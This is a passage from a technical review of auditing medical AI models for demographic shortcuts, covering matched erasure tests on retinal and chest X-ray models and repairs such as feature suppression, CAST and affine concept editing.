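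Part of this cost may have nothing to do with age or sex, because removing any two directions can discard useful information. To measure that part, the auditor gives each patient the age and sex of another, randomly chosen patient and erases the directions that result. The excess cost is what remains after subtracting the average over 20 such shuffles:

$$E = \Delta_M - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \Delta_M^{(k)}$$

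In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasing age and sex lowered AUC on matched patients by 0.023, but erasing shuffled demographics lowered it by 0.024. An auditor who didn't subtract the shuffled result would have reported a large overlap.

A single pairing can mislead by chance, so the auditor repeats the test with 20 random pairings. Sharma counts a result as an overlap if the average excess is −0.001 AUC or lower and $E$ is negative in at least 18 pairings. The result counts as a shortcut if erasure significantly lowered AUC on the full set of patients but the average excess is not negative, or $E$ is negative in ten pairings or fewer. The pairings reuse the same patients, so these counts measure how stable the result is, not its statistical significance.

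PAPILA, a collection of retinal photographs, contains 87 eyes with glaucoma and 333 healthy ones, and the healthy participants are younger. A glaucoma classifier using activations from RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million retinal images, had an AUC of 0.826. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUC by 0.057, to about 0.769.

Of the 87 glaucoma eyes, 79 found a healthy partner. This was too few to match on sex as well, so Sharma matched PAPILA on age alone. Averaged over the 20 pairings, erasure now raised the AUC by 0.010, while erasing shuffled demographics lowered it by 0.007. The excess was therefore

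$$E = 0.010 - (-0.007) = +0.017$$

and it was negative in only one pairing, so the rule gives a shortcut. The classifier could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.77, although age and sex alone did no better than chance.

With so few pairs, a moderate overlap could still go undetected. As a second check, Sharma measured how much performance dropped after erasure within three broad age bands. The drop was only 0.006, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.042 to a gain of 0.030.

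### Twelve combinations of model and disease

Sharma applied the test to six models. Three used retinal photographs from PAPILA and ODIR-5K, a larger collection with 316 glaucoma eyes. The other three used chest X-rays from NIH ChestX-ray14, in which the diseases were cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The table gives the drop in performance on all patients, the average excess after matching, and the number of pairings out of 20 in which the excess was negative.

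| Disease and dataset | Model | Cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | −0.022 | −0.008 (19) | −0.0003 (10) |
| | DINOv2 | −0.008 | +0.001 (9) | −0.0009 (10) |
| | Dual-IFM | −0.021 | −0.003 (13) | +0.0005 (9) |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 (1) | not run |
| | DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 (8) | not run |
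| | Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 (1) | not run |
| Cardiomegaly, NIH | RAD-DINO | −0.016 | −0.002 (18) | +0.0005 (5) |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.026 | −0.006 (20) | 0.0000 (8) |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.023 | −0.008 (20) | −0.0002 (12) |
| Effusion, NIH | RAD-DINO | −0.013 | +0.0003 (2) | +0.0004 (1) |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.022 | −0.0004 (18) | −0.0004 (17) |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.016 | 0.0000 (9) | +0.0003 (2) |

Erasure alone significantly reduced performance in all 12 combinations. After age matching, four still met the rule for an overlap (RETFound on ODIR-5K and all three models for cardiomegaly). None did after matching on sex as well. The sick and healthy patients had also differed in sex, which the X-ray models encode almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), so their classifiers could use it. An auditor who matched only on age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology. Sharma therefore recommends matching on every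 recorded attribute that the auditor erases.

After the fullest matching available, no combination met the rule for an overlap. Two combinations had negative counts in the inconclusive range, but their excesses were tiny.

How strongly a model encoded age did not predict how much its classifier relied on age. On PAPILA, a linear model could explain 65% of the variation in age from RETFound's activations and only 34% from DINOv2's, yet erasing age reduced performance more for DINOv2. Kim and colleagues removed 24 patient attributes, one at a time, from X-ray embeddings and found that the strength of an attribute's association with a finding was a better predictor, explaining about half of the variation in performance loss. Removing sex, which could be predicted from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.94, lowered performance by less than 0.001, while removing heart failure, which could be predicted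 with an AUC of only 0.77, lowered it by 0.018.

### Checks with planted answers

A test that finds no overlap is useful only if it would detect any that existed. Sharma therefore altered real data so that the right answer was known.

The first check added age confounding. Sharma kept all the ODIR-5K glaucoma eyes and drew 2,500 healthy ones, either at random or favoring younger people. Favoring younger people widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years and nearly doubled RETFound's performance loss from erasure, from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess loss after age matching barely changed (−0.006 and −0.005), so matching had removed the added confounding.

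The second check planted an overlap by shifting every sick patient's activations along the age direction, so that the disease "looked older" at any age. On ODIR-5K, shifts of 0.25 and 0.5 standard deviations gave excesses of −0.004 and −0.007. In one of the X-ray models, the same shifts gave −0.010 and −0.024.

The third check was for false alarms. Sharma invented diagnoses that depended on true age and on a part of the activations unrelated to age or sex, so the correct answer was always a shortcut. The test gave a false overlap in none of six attempts with RETFound and in three of six with DINOv2, where the false excess reached 0.005 AUC. Pairing patients of exactly the same age did not help, so Sharma treats 0.005 as the smallest excess the test can resolve.

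That limit matters most for glaucoma. The larger planted overlap lowered AUC by 0.125 on all ODIR-5K patients, but the excess was only 0.007 because the classifier could rebuild much of the erased signal from other, correlated directions. The smaller one lowered AUC by 0.081, and its excess was below the limit, so an auditor would have to disregard that excess. Glaucoma and ageing may well share visible changes that the test is too weak to detect. The evidence against an overlap is stronger for cardiomegaly, where even the smaller planted overlap produced an excess well above the limit.

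### A cost without a shortcut or an overlap

Concluding that a model relies on a demographic shortcut can also be misleading. As described earlier, He and colleagues proved that when an attribute and a diagnosis are associated, erasing the attribute conflicts with any linear score that reflects only the diagnosis. This suggests a third reason erasure can reduce performance, besides shortcuts and overlap.

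Suppose one neuron responds only to glaucoma (0 for healthy, 1 for sick) and another only to ageing (0 for young, 1 for old). If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have glaucoma, the group averages are (0.3, 1) and (0.1, 0). The age direction is their difference, (0.2, 1). Erasing it leaves only one combination of the two neurons, the glaucoma neuron minus 0.2 times the ageing neuron. The ageing neuron now lowers older patients' scores and adds its noise to the glaucoma signal. Accuracy falls even if the original classifier used only the glaucoma neuron.

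Among matched pairs, half of each age group is sick. The age direction becomes (0, 1), so erasing it leaves the glaucoma neuron untouched and no longer reduces performance. The test would then wrongly indicate that the classifier had used age as a shortcut.

Cataract may be a real example. In ODIR-5K, age and sex alone predict it with an AUC of 0.725. Erasing age and sex lowered the three retinal models' AUCs by 0.010 to 0.012, and this drop disappeared after age matching, as it would with a shortcut. But the models' AUCs were 0.968 to 0.973 on all eyes and still 0.955 to 0.961 on age-matched eyes, and Sharma concludes that the models did not depend on age.

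### Auditing from scores alone

Two further statistics help to resolve this ambiguity, and an auditor can compute them from the model's scores without seeing any activations. The first is the rank correlation between score and age among healthy people:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Spearman}(\text{score}, \text{age} \mid \text{healthy})$$

In the two-neuron example, a classifier that uses only the glaucoma neuron gives healthy people the same score at any age, so $\rho$ is zero. Both a shortcut and an overlap make it positive. A positive $\rho$ together with no excess after matching is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than either result alone. The second statistic is the fall in AUC when the auditor scores only age-matched patients:

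$$D = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{matched}}$$

On PAPILA, $\rho$ was 0.26 to 0.30 for the three models, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K, where age and glaucoma are less closely associated. An ophthalmologist examined the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest RETFound scores and the ten with the lowest, without knowing their ages or scores. The high-scoring eyes came from people 15 years older on average. The two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios (0.35 and 0.37), a standard sign of glaucoma, which is some evidence against an overlap. But five of the eight high-scoring photographs rated for quality were fair or poor, compared with none of the nine low-scoring ones. The model may be responding to blur that is more common in older eyes.

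Hospitals often fine-tune a foundation model, meaning they train the network itself further on their own task. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks, using three random seeds.

| | AUC | $\rho$ in eyes without glaucoma | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, frozen | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827–0.837 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.097–0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, frozen | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
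| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910–0.912 | 0.15 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning left overall accuracy unchanged but nearly doubled the correlation with age. Subtracting $D$ from the overall AUC gives the AUC among people of similar age, which fell from about 0.78 to between 0.72 and 0.74. This drop would not show up in the overall AUC alone. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved accuracy both overall and among people of similar age. ODIR-5K is larger than PAPILA and less confounded by age, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the better result.

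### Dictionary features that respond to both disease and age

Sharma also trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features each on the three retinal models, and ranked the features by how well they predicted glaucoma and by how well they predicted an age of 60 or over. Seven of RETFound's 20 best glaucoma features were also among its 20 best age features, compared with six for Dual-IFM and two for DINOv2. With shuffled demographics, the average overlap was at most 0.3 features.

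These features could reflect either a demographic shortcut or a real clinical overlap, and an auditor could easily mistake one for the other. One might respond to a change in the optic disc that both glaucoma and ageing cause. Another might respond to general signs of ageing and predict glaucoma only because the patients with glaucoma are older. Both would appear in both lists, and the comparison with shuffled data wouldn't separate them, because shuffling also breaks any real link between age and disease.

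A mixed feature also does not show that the classifier relies on age. Suppose one feature's strength is a disease sign plus an ageing sign, and another's is the ageing sign alone. A classifier that subtracts the second from the first recovers the disease sign exactly, so it depends heavily on a mixed feature without relying on age.

An auditor could measure how well the feature predicts glaucoma within age-matched pairs. If its AUC drops to about 0.5, the feature had predicted glaucoma only through age. If the AUC stays high and the feature also rises with age in healthy eyes, the feature reflects an overlap between signs of aging and signs of glaucoma. Ablating the feature would test whether the classifier uses it.

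Comparing datasets can also expose a shortcut. When Sharma applied RETFound's ODIR-5K dictionary to PAPILA, its strongest age feature became one of the best predictors of glaucoma. The feature was the same, but in PAPILA the patients with glaucoma were much older than the healthy ones.

Expert review can assess whether a feature is clinically meaningful, but a meaningful feature located on the optic disc can still reflect ageing instead of glaucoma. The ophthalmologist reviewed 19 RETFound features, chosen because they predicted glaucoma, three other eye conditions or age, and saw the six images that most activated each one. She judged 13 clinically meaningful. Sharma's automated labels had already marked four of the six rejected features as responses to the image border or to poor image quality. She also rejected a cataract feature that responded to haze from the lens, although a cataract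 is a clouding of the lens. The review involved one clinician and was mainly useful for identifying likely artefacts.

### Changing how much age a model learns

An earlier method, ShorT, retrains the whole model instead of erasing directions from a frozen one. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray networks with one output for disease and one for age. They changed the size and sign of the age output's influence on training to make the shared layers encode age more or less strongly. They trained 125 versions and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age. If so, they concluded that the model was taking a shortcut.

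For pleural effusion in the NIH collection, the relation was weak but significant, with a rank correlation of 0.22 in the direction of a shortcut. The correlation rose to 0.67 with training data selected so that patients with effusion were 11 years older than those without, and it was not significant with age-balanced data. Sharma's test also found an age shortcut for effusion in this collection.

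ShorT can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. In a skin disease model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its accuracy for acne varied with age. But changing how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on that variation. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or less reliable labels.

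They count the use of an attribute as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, whereas Sharma tests whether the erasure cost depends on the association between the attribute and the diagnosis. A doctor who considers glaucoma more likely in a 75-year-old than in a 40-year-old uses such an association, and may be right to. A shortcut in Sharma's sense is therefore a reason to ask whether the association will hold where the hospital uses the model, and whether the extra false alarms among older people are acceptable.

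ShorT gives further evidence that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor guide to its fairness when the training data differ. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% after training on biased data. Encoding strength can be more informative when models share a task and dataset. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained with different methods and settings to recognise X-rays with no disease. Networks that encoded age more strongly had larger gaps between age groups (correlation 0.82).

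### Equipment, race and insurance

Matching patients on age and sex does not remove differences between hospitals and machines. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites research in which the model of scanner used strongly predicted hip fracture labels. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reported the same kind of problem in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*.

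Equipment could also create a false overlap between age and disease. Suppose a hospital uses portable X-ray machines mainly for patients who are very ill or very old. The age direction will then include the look of a portable image. Within age-matched pairs, the sicker patient is still more likely to have had a portable X-ray, so erasing the age direction removes a cue that helps with the diagnosis. Diagnostic performance therefore still drops in the matched comparison, and the auditor concludes that the disease resembles ageing when both are only correlated with the machine. Matching on machine and view would prevent this, if the hospital recorded them.

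No one appears to have published a matched erasure test for race or insurance type. A test for race would pair sick and healthy patients of the same race, age and sex. It would also have to match them on X-ray view, a suspected cue to race, because *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* notes that view can differ between groups within one hospital.

There may be little for such a test to explain. When Kim and colleagues removed race from chest X-ray embeddings without any matching, diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.0015 on average, less than the test can resolve. The largest AUC gap between four racial groups stayed almost the same, going from 0.071 to 0.070. But averages can hide effects on individual diseases. Brown and colleagues used ShorT on a cardiomegaly model and found that versions that encoded race more strongly were less fair. Some versions were fairer than the original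 and just as accurate.

An auditor of the readmission model could pair each patient who returned to hospital with one who did not, matching on insurance type, age and sex, and then erase the insurance direction. It could be hard to find enough pairs, since each added matching variable rules out potential partners. The insurance signal in X-rays is also diffuse, so a classifier might rebuild it from other directions, as happened with the planted overlap in the retinal images.

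Missed appointments may predict readmission even among patients with the same insurance. If they are also more common among publicly insured patients, erasing the insurance direction would remove some of that information and lower accuracy within matched pairs. The test would then show a social overlap rather than a biological one, and the hospital would still have to decide whether to let missed appointments affect a patient's care. Brown and colleagues are stricter about attributes that are social constructs, such as race, and suggest that any use of them in a prediction may be a shortcut.

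## Suppressing features to repair a model

Suppose a hospital decides that insurance type should not affect its readmission scores. It can set the dictionary features responsible for the effect to zero whenever the model runs, or subtract them during training so that the later layers learn to work without them. It can also shift activations along a single direction that represents insurance type. If the model follows instructions, the hospital can tell it to ignore insurance.

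| Repair | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing features | Chosen features in one or a few layers | A dictionary and a reliable list of features |
| Subtracting features during fine-tuning | The same features, and the weights of later layers | Also labelled training data |
| Shifting along a direction | Each activation vector's position on one line | Examples from both groups |
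| Instructing the model | The prompt | A model that follows instructions |

### Zeroing race features in invented patient stories

Ahsan and Wallace first tried zeroing on an easy task, asking the two Gemma 2 models to invent a short case history for a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race. They chose conditions that strongly activated the race feature described earlier, then set that feature to zero. For comparison, they left the model unchanged and added a sentence to the prompt telling it to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes. The table gives the share of 500 case histories in which the patient was Black.

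| Condition and model | No repair | Instruction | Feature zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (smaller model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Zeroing one feature lowered the share by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the instruction. Each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

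A lower share isn't necessarily more accurate, though, since a model that never described a Black patient would score best on this measure. A better target would be the actual share of Black patients among people with each condition, which Ahsan and Wallace don't give. They also don't report what happens after zeroing a random feature, or after only replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction.

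### The same repair on real notes

A harder test required the models to answer "Yes" or "No" about a patient. In three tasks, the model read a summary of a real hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. Ahsan and Wallace left out notes that already discussed the condition. A fourth task, Q-Pain, asked whether to give pain medication to patients who should all receive it. Each case came in two versions, one describing the patient as Black and the other as white.

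The first column of figures shows how much higher the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit was for the Black version. The second shows how much that score changed when the researchers zeroed all the race features they had found.

| Task | Model | Gap between Black and white versions | Change in score after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
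| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The largest was 0.51 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of "Yes" to 62%. In the pain task, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

The percentages in the last column are small, but they don't measure how much of the racial gap closed. If the Black version scores 2.2 and the white version 2.0, a repair that moves both to 2.1 removes the gap while changing each score by only about 5%. Measured directly, the gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of its original size, and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension, about a sixth. It didn't change in the other three tasks. Zeroing race features in five consecutive layers worked no better.

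A one-sentence instruction reduced the racial gap more than suppressing features did. When Ahsan and Wallace told the models not to make assumptions about a patient based on race, the gap shrank significantly in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, the instruction over-corrected, and the model became more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients.

### Dispersed, entangled or missed

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models represent race fairly compactly when they generate a story. When they process a real note, race may be spread over many features and entangled with clinical concepts, so removing it would also remove clinical information. The auditor would also have to guess whether each clinical feature was really a proxy for race, and an interpretable dictionary should avoid that kind of guesswork.

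Other work fits the first half of this explanation. Ahsan and colleagues could change a patient's race more reliably by patching eleven layers than by patching one. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), researchers zeroed the 100 most suspicious features of each of three kinds, one at a time. No single removal made stereotyped sentences more than 2.38% less likely, and the average effect was close to zero. They conclude that many redundant components share the bias. But removing features one at a time can't distinguish redundant features from irrelevant ones, which would require removing them in groups.

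The dictionary may also have missed the relevant features. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared ablations using several collections of dictionaries. Ablating features from Llama Scope reduced bias by far the most, while ablating features from two multilingual collections had almost no effect. An auditor with only one of the multilingual collections might have wrongly concluded that the bias was too dispersed to remove. Ahsan and Wallace also chose their features by label, which doesn't ensure that the model uses them to answer the question.

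Their paired notes could help to separate these explanations. The two versions differ only in the stated race, so any difference between their activations must come from race. At each token, the dictionary splits that difference into features and an error:

$$h^{B} - h^{W} = \sum_j \left(z_j^{B} - z_j^{W}\right) d_j + \left(\varepsilon^{B} - \varepsilon^{W}\right)$$

An auditor could copy one part of the difference at a time from the white version's run into the Black version's run and see how much of the gap closes. Copying the whole difference at every token in a layer must close the gap completely, because the later layers then receive identical inputs. If the labelled race features close little of the gap and hundreds of clinical features together close most of it, race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical information. If the error term closes it, the dictionary has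 not captured race. The two versions need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

### Subtracting features during training

A model might cope better with losing features if it were trained without them. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) presents such a method, called CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning). Mu and Chen trained models to predict from discharge notes which intensive-care patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They suppressed features for documentation artefacts, such as line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace names in anonymised notes. They did not target race, insurance or any other protected or sensitive attribute.

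CAST freezes the model up to the layer where the dictionary applies and trains the layers after it. In between, it subtracts the set $A$ of artefact features from the activation vector at each token $t$:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in A} z_{tj}\, d_j$$

Subtracting a feature from the original vector preserves everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the toy dictionary from the first section, the original vector was (1.2, 2.3, 0.8) and its reconstruction was (1.2, 2.2, 0.8). Subtracting the public-insurance feature from the original gives (1.2, 1.7, 0). Zeroing the feature and using the reconstruction gives (1.2, 1.6, 0), which also removes 0.1 from the second coordinate that is unrelated to the repair.

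To choose which features to suppress, Mu and Chen showed a language model the ten passages that activated each feature most. They did this three times and suppressed a feature only if the model classified it as both an artefact and unrelated to mortality in every run. About half of the features classified as artefacts in at least one run met this condition.

The data contained 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them from patients who died. The baselines for CAST were ordinary fine-tuning, deleting the visible artefacts from the text, and two other methods that use the dictionary, SAE-Probe and Self-Regul. SAE-Probe trains a simple classifier on feature strengths. Self-Regul removes the artefact features from a frozen model's output and penalises the classifier for relying on them. The table gives AUCs for two medical language models, with top-k dictionaries at two layers.

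| | ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | Longformer, layer 8 | Longformer, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| Artefacts deleted from text | 0.823 | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| SAE-Probe | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| Self-Regul | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| CAST | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.874 |

CAST significantly outperformed fine-tuning in three of these four settings, by 0.007 to 0.026. The choice of features also mattered. Performance fell when Mu and Chen instead suppressed the same number of mortality-related features.

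The evidence for better decisions is weaker. Mu and Chen also report F1, which is high only if a model identifies most deaths and gives few false alarms. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, CAST significantly improved F1 in five of eight comparisons, which include a second type of dictionary. When they chose the best threshold for each model on validation data, none of the eight improvements was significant. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from shifting scores relative to 0.5. GPT-4, with no training on the task, had an F1 of 0.324, against 0.323 for the best CAST model at the fixed threshold. Each model was trained only once, so the significance tests don't account for variation between training runs.

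CAST lists the features that contributed to each prediction. Mu and Chen estimate each feature's effect on the score with the gradient method Ahsan and Wallace used. On 30 notes, they compared the estimates for about 180 features per note with the exact effect of removing each one. The estimated ranking closely matched the exact one, with an average rank correlation of 0.976, but the estimated sizes were less accurate, with an average relative error of 38%.

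The list can be wrong if the labels are wrong. One feature that raised predicted mortality is labeled "COPD exacerbation" (a worsening of chronic lung disease). But its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call a doctor after discharge. If so, CAST kept a feature for boilerplate because the language model mislabeled it as a disease.

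An auditor could put insurance features in the set $A$, but the training labels would still link insurance to readmission. The trainable layers could reduce the training error by reconstructing insurance status from missed appointments and other remaining cues. Retraining worked well in the gender experiment with sparse feature circuits, where a few words indicated gender, but the signal for insurance is more diffuse. After training, the auditor would need to fit a new probe to the final layer and test again whether the model relies on insurance status. Mu and Chen didn't compare results between patient groups, and they warn that artefact features may carry demographic information.

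### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a repair that needs no dictionary. They took made-up decision scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender and averaged the model's activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, divided by each neuron's standard deviation and scaled to length one, gave a direction $u$. They then edited every activation vector:

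$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u$$

Here $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If these averages are 3 and 1, then $b$ is 2, and an activation at 3.5 moves to 2. Erasing the direction completely would move it to 0, below both averages. In early trials, complete erasure left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving activations to the midpoint, called affine concept editing, avoided this problem. Karvonen and Marks applied it to race and gender at every token and layer.

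They tested it on hiring decisions. Models read 111 real résumés and decided whom to interview. Names and pronouns signalled whether each candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which kept bias low when the prompt was short. The researchers then added a job location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for White candidates, averaged over the four instructions.

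| Model | Short prompt | With company details | With company details and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The company details brought back a bias of up to 12 points despite the instructions, and editing nearly eliminated it. Three commercial models, including GPT-4o, also favoured Black candidates, by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to write out their reasoning removed that gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever realistic details caused a bias, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity-related language from Meta's description didn't change this.

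The averages slightly overstate how well editing worked, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. With one instruction, the edited Mistral model favoured White candidates by 3.2 points, and with another it favoured Black candidates by 1.8.

The result most relevant to proxies comes from résumés without names, to which Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White university such as Georgetown. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B both favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After editing, they favoured the other group by 1.0 and 2.2 points. The edit used a race direction computed from other scenarios, yet it removed most of the proxy's effect. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but a race direction would be less likely to remove an effect of prestige.

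### Why instructions worked in one setting and failed in another

A one-sentence instruction reduced racial bias in most of the clinical tasks, while four longer instructions failed in hiring. The amount of other text in the prompt may explain the difference. The clinical prompts had one question and a case averaging between 171 and 767 tokens. In hiring, too, instructions worked when the prompt was short. An auditor could test this by adding text that a hospital's real prompt might include, such as its discharge policy or a warning that beds are scarce.

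Other hiring studies give reasons not to rely on prompts. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a fairness instruction did not remove a preference for women when models read Japanese résumés. The researchers conclude that a repair must address the name itself. But anonymising résumés isn't enough either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural cues and still found demographic bias. Asking the models for a rationale tended to increase the bias, whereas Karvonen and Marks found that written reasoning sometimes helped.

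The two repairs inside the model also had different results, but they were tested on different tasks. Ahsan and Wallace changed at most nine features in one layer, or the race features in five layers. Karvonen and Marks changed a whole direction in every layer. Applying affine editing to the clinical notes would help show whether the feature repair failed because of the task or because it was too narrow.

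### Turning several features into one direction

Dictionary features can also supply the direction to remove. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, call their version Select-and-Project. They worked with image embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and tried to remove gender. First they selected the 16 features whose strengths differed most between photographs of men and women. They then trained a classifier to predict gender from those features and used its weights $w_j$ to combine them into one direction:

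$$v = \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, e_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected features and $e_j$ contains the encoder weights that detect feature $j$. Most methods use the decoder direction $d_j$ instead. The last step uses the same kind of projection that Ravfogel and colleagues used to remove $v$ from every embedding.

The weights matter because features rarely represent gender alone. Suppose one feature detects "human and male", with direction (1, 1), and another detects "human and female", with direction (1, −1). Removing both directions would delete all information about humans, including their hair. A gender classifier would give the two features opposite weights, so the weighted sum of their directions, (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), contains only gender.

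The researchers used the embeddings to search for celebrity photographs by hair colour. Gender skew in the table compares the shares of men and women in the top 500 results with their shares in the whole collection, and 0 means no difference. The last column gives the AUC for the group whose hair colour was classified worst.

| | Gender skew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.114 | 0.755 |
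| Selected features subtracted | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| All 16 encoder directions removed | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| One combined direction removed | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| Direction from an ordinary probe removed | 0.146 | 0.754 |

Subtracting the features reduced the skew but almost destroyed the model's ability to recognise hair colour in the worst group. The combined direction reduced the skew less but kept that ability. It also did better than a direction from an ordinary probe, perhaps because the 16 selected features contained fewer accidental cues for the classifier to fit. The researchers didn't compare the combined direction with one computed from group averages, as in affine editing.

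Bărbălau and colleagues report that their method beats conventional use of a dictionary by a factor of up to 3.2. That figure comes from comparing the method with a version that chose its features differently and raised the skew to 0.260, more than twice the unrepaired level. The method handles only attributes with two values, so it would need an extension to handle insurance with three categories.

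### Correcting mistakes in triage

Repairing a model can also mean making it use information it already represents. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by trying to make two language models detect hazards they had missed in patient cases. The test used 400 cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention. One model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can change. The other, Qwen 2.5 7B, is an ordinary language model.

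| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 dictionary features to a target strength (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strongest setting (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering along a probe-layer direction, strongest setting (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

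Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The last two methods had a net benefit at high strength but none at ordinary strength. They are nearly the same method, since both push the model, at adjacent layers, along the average difference between hazards it caught and hazards it missed. The researchers computed that difference from the same cases they then tried to correct, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new patients.

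The dictionary's failure is weak evidence about dictionaries in general, because Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 activation vectors, compared with about 410 million for CAST, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, compared with 64 for CAST. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But even intervening on random features changed no answers, so an auditor who got this result should first confirm that the intervention was reaching the model.

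A linear probe on Qwen's activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model itself caught only 45% of hazards. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but an AUC and a detection rate aren't comparable. A more careful reading of the model's answers also put the detection rate at 73%. The probe may still be useful without repairing the model. The researchers propose running it alongside the model to flag cases for human review.

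### Side effects to measure after a repair

An auditor should report each group's rate separately, because a smaller gap doesn't show how each rate changed. In the hiring test with Meta's details, editing closed Mistral's racial gap by lowering the interview rate for Black candidates from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%. In Gemma 3 12B, the rates rose from 59% for Black candidates and 48% for White candidates to 67% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't explain why both rates rose above the 59% of the group the model had favoured. If a repair to the readmission model also raised both groups' rates, the hospital might have far more patients to follow up than its staff could handle. The auditor would have to reset the threshold and recalculate missed cases and false alarms in each group.

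Editing can also weaken a model's unrelated abilities. Affine editing lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by less than half a point for Gemma 2 and Mistral, 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. A clinical model needs a more specific check, such as whether it still recognises risks in pregnancy after an auditor has suppressed its gender features.

Shan and Mueller ran this kind of check by testing whether the model could still infer gender or race from a name. Ablating one set of gender features reduced stereotyping about professions by about 6% and slightly improved name recognition. But ablating the features with the largest estimated effect on answers about education increased bias. They call this failure "prior collapse", presumably because the model gives a default answer when it loses the information it was using.

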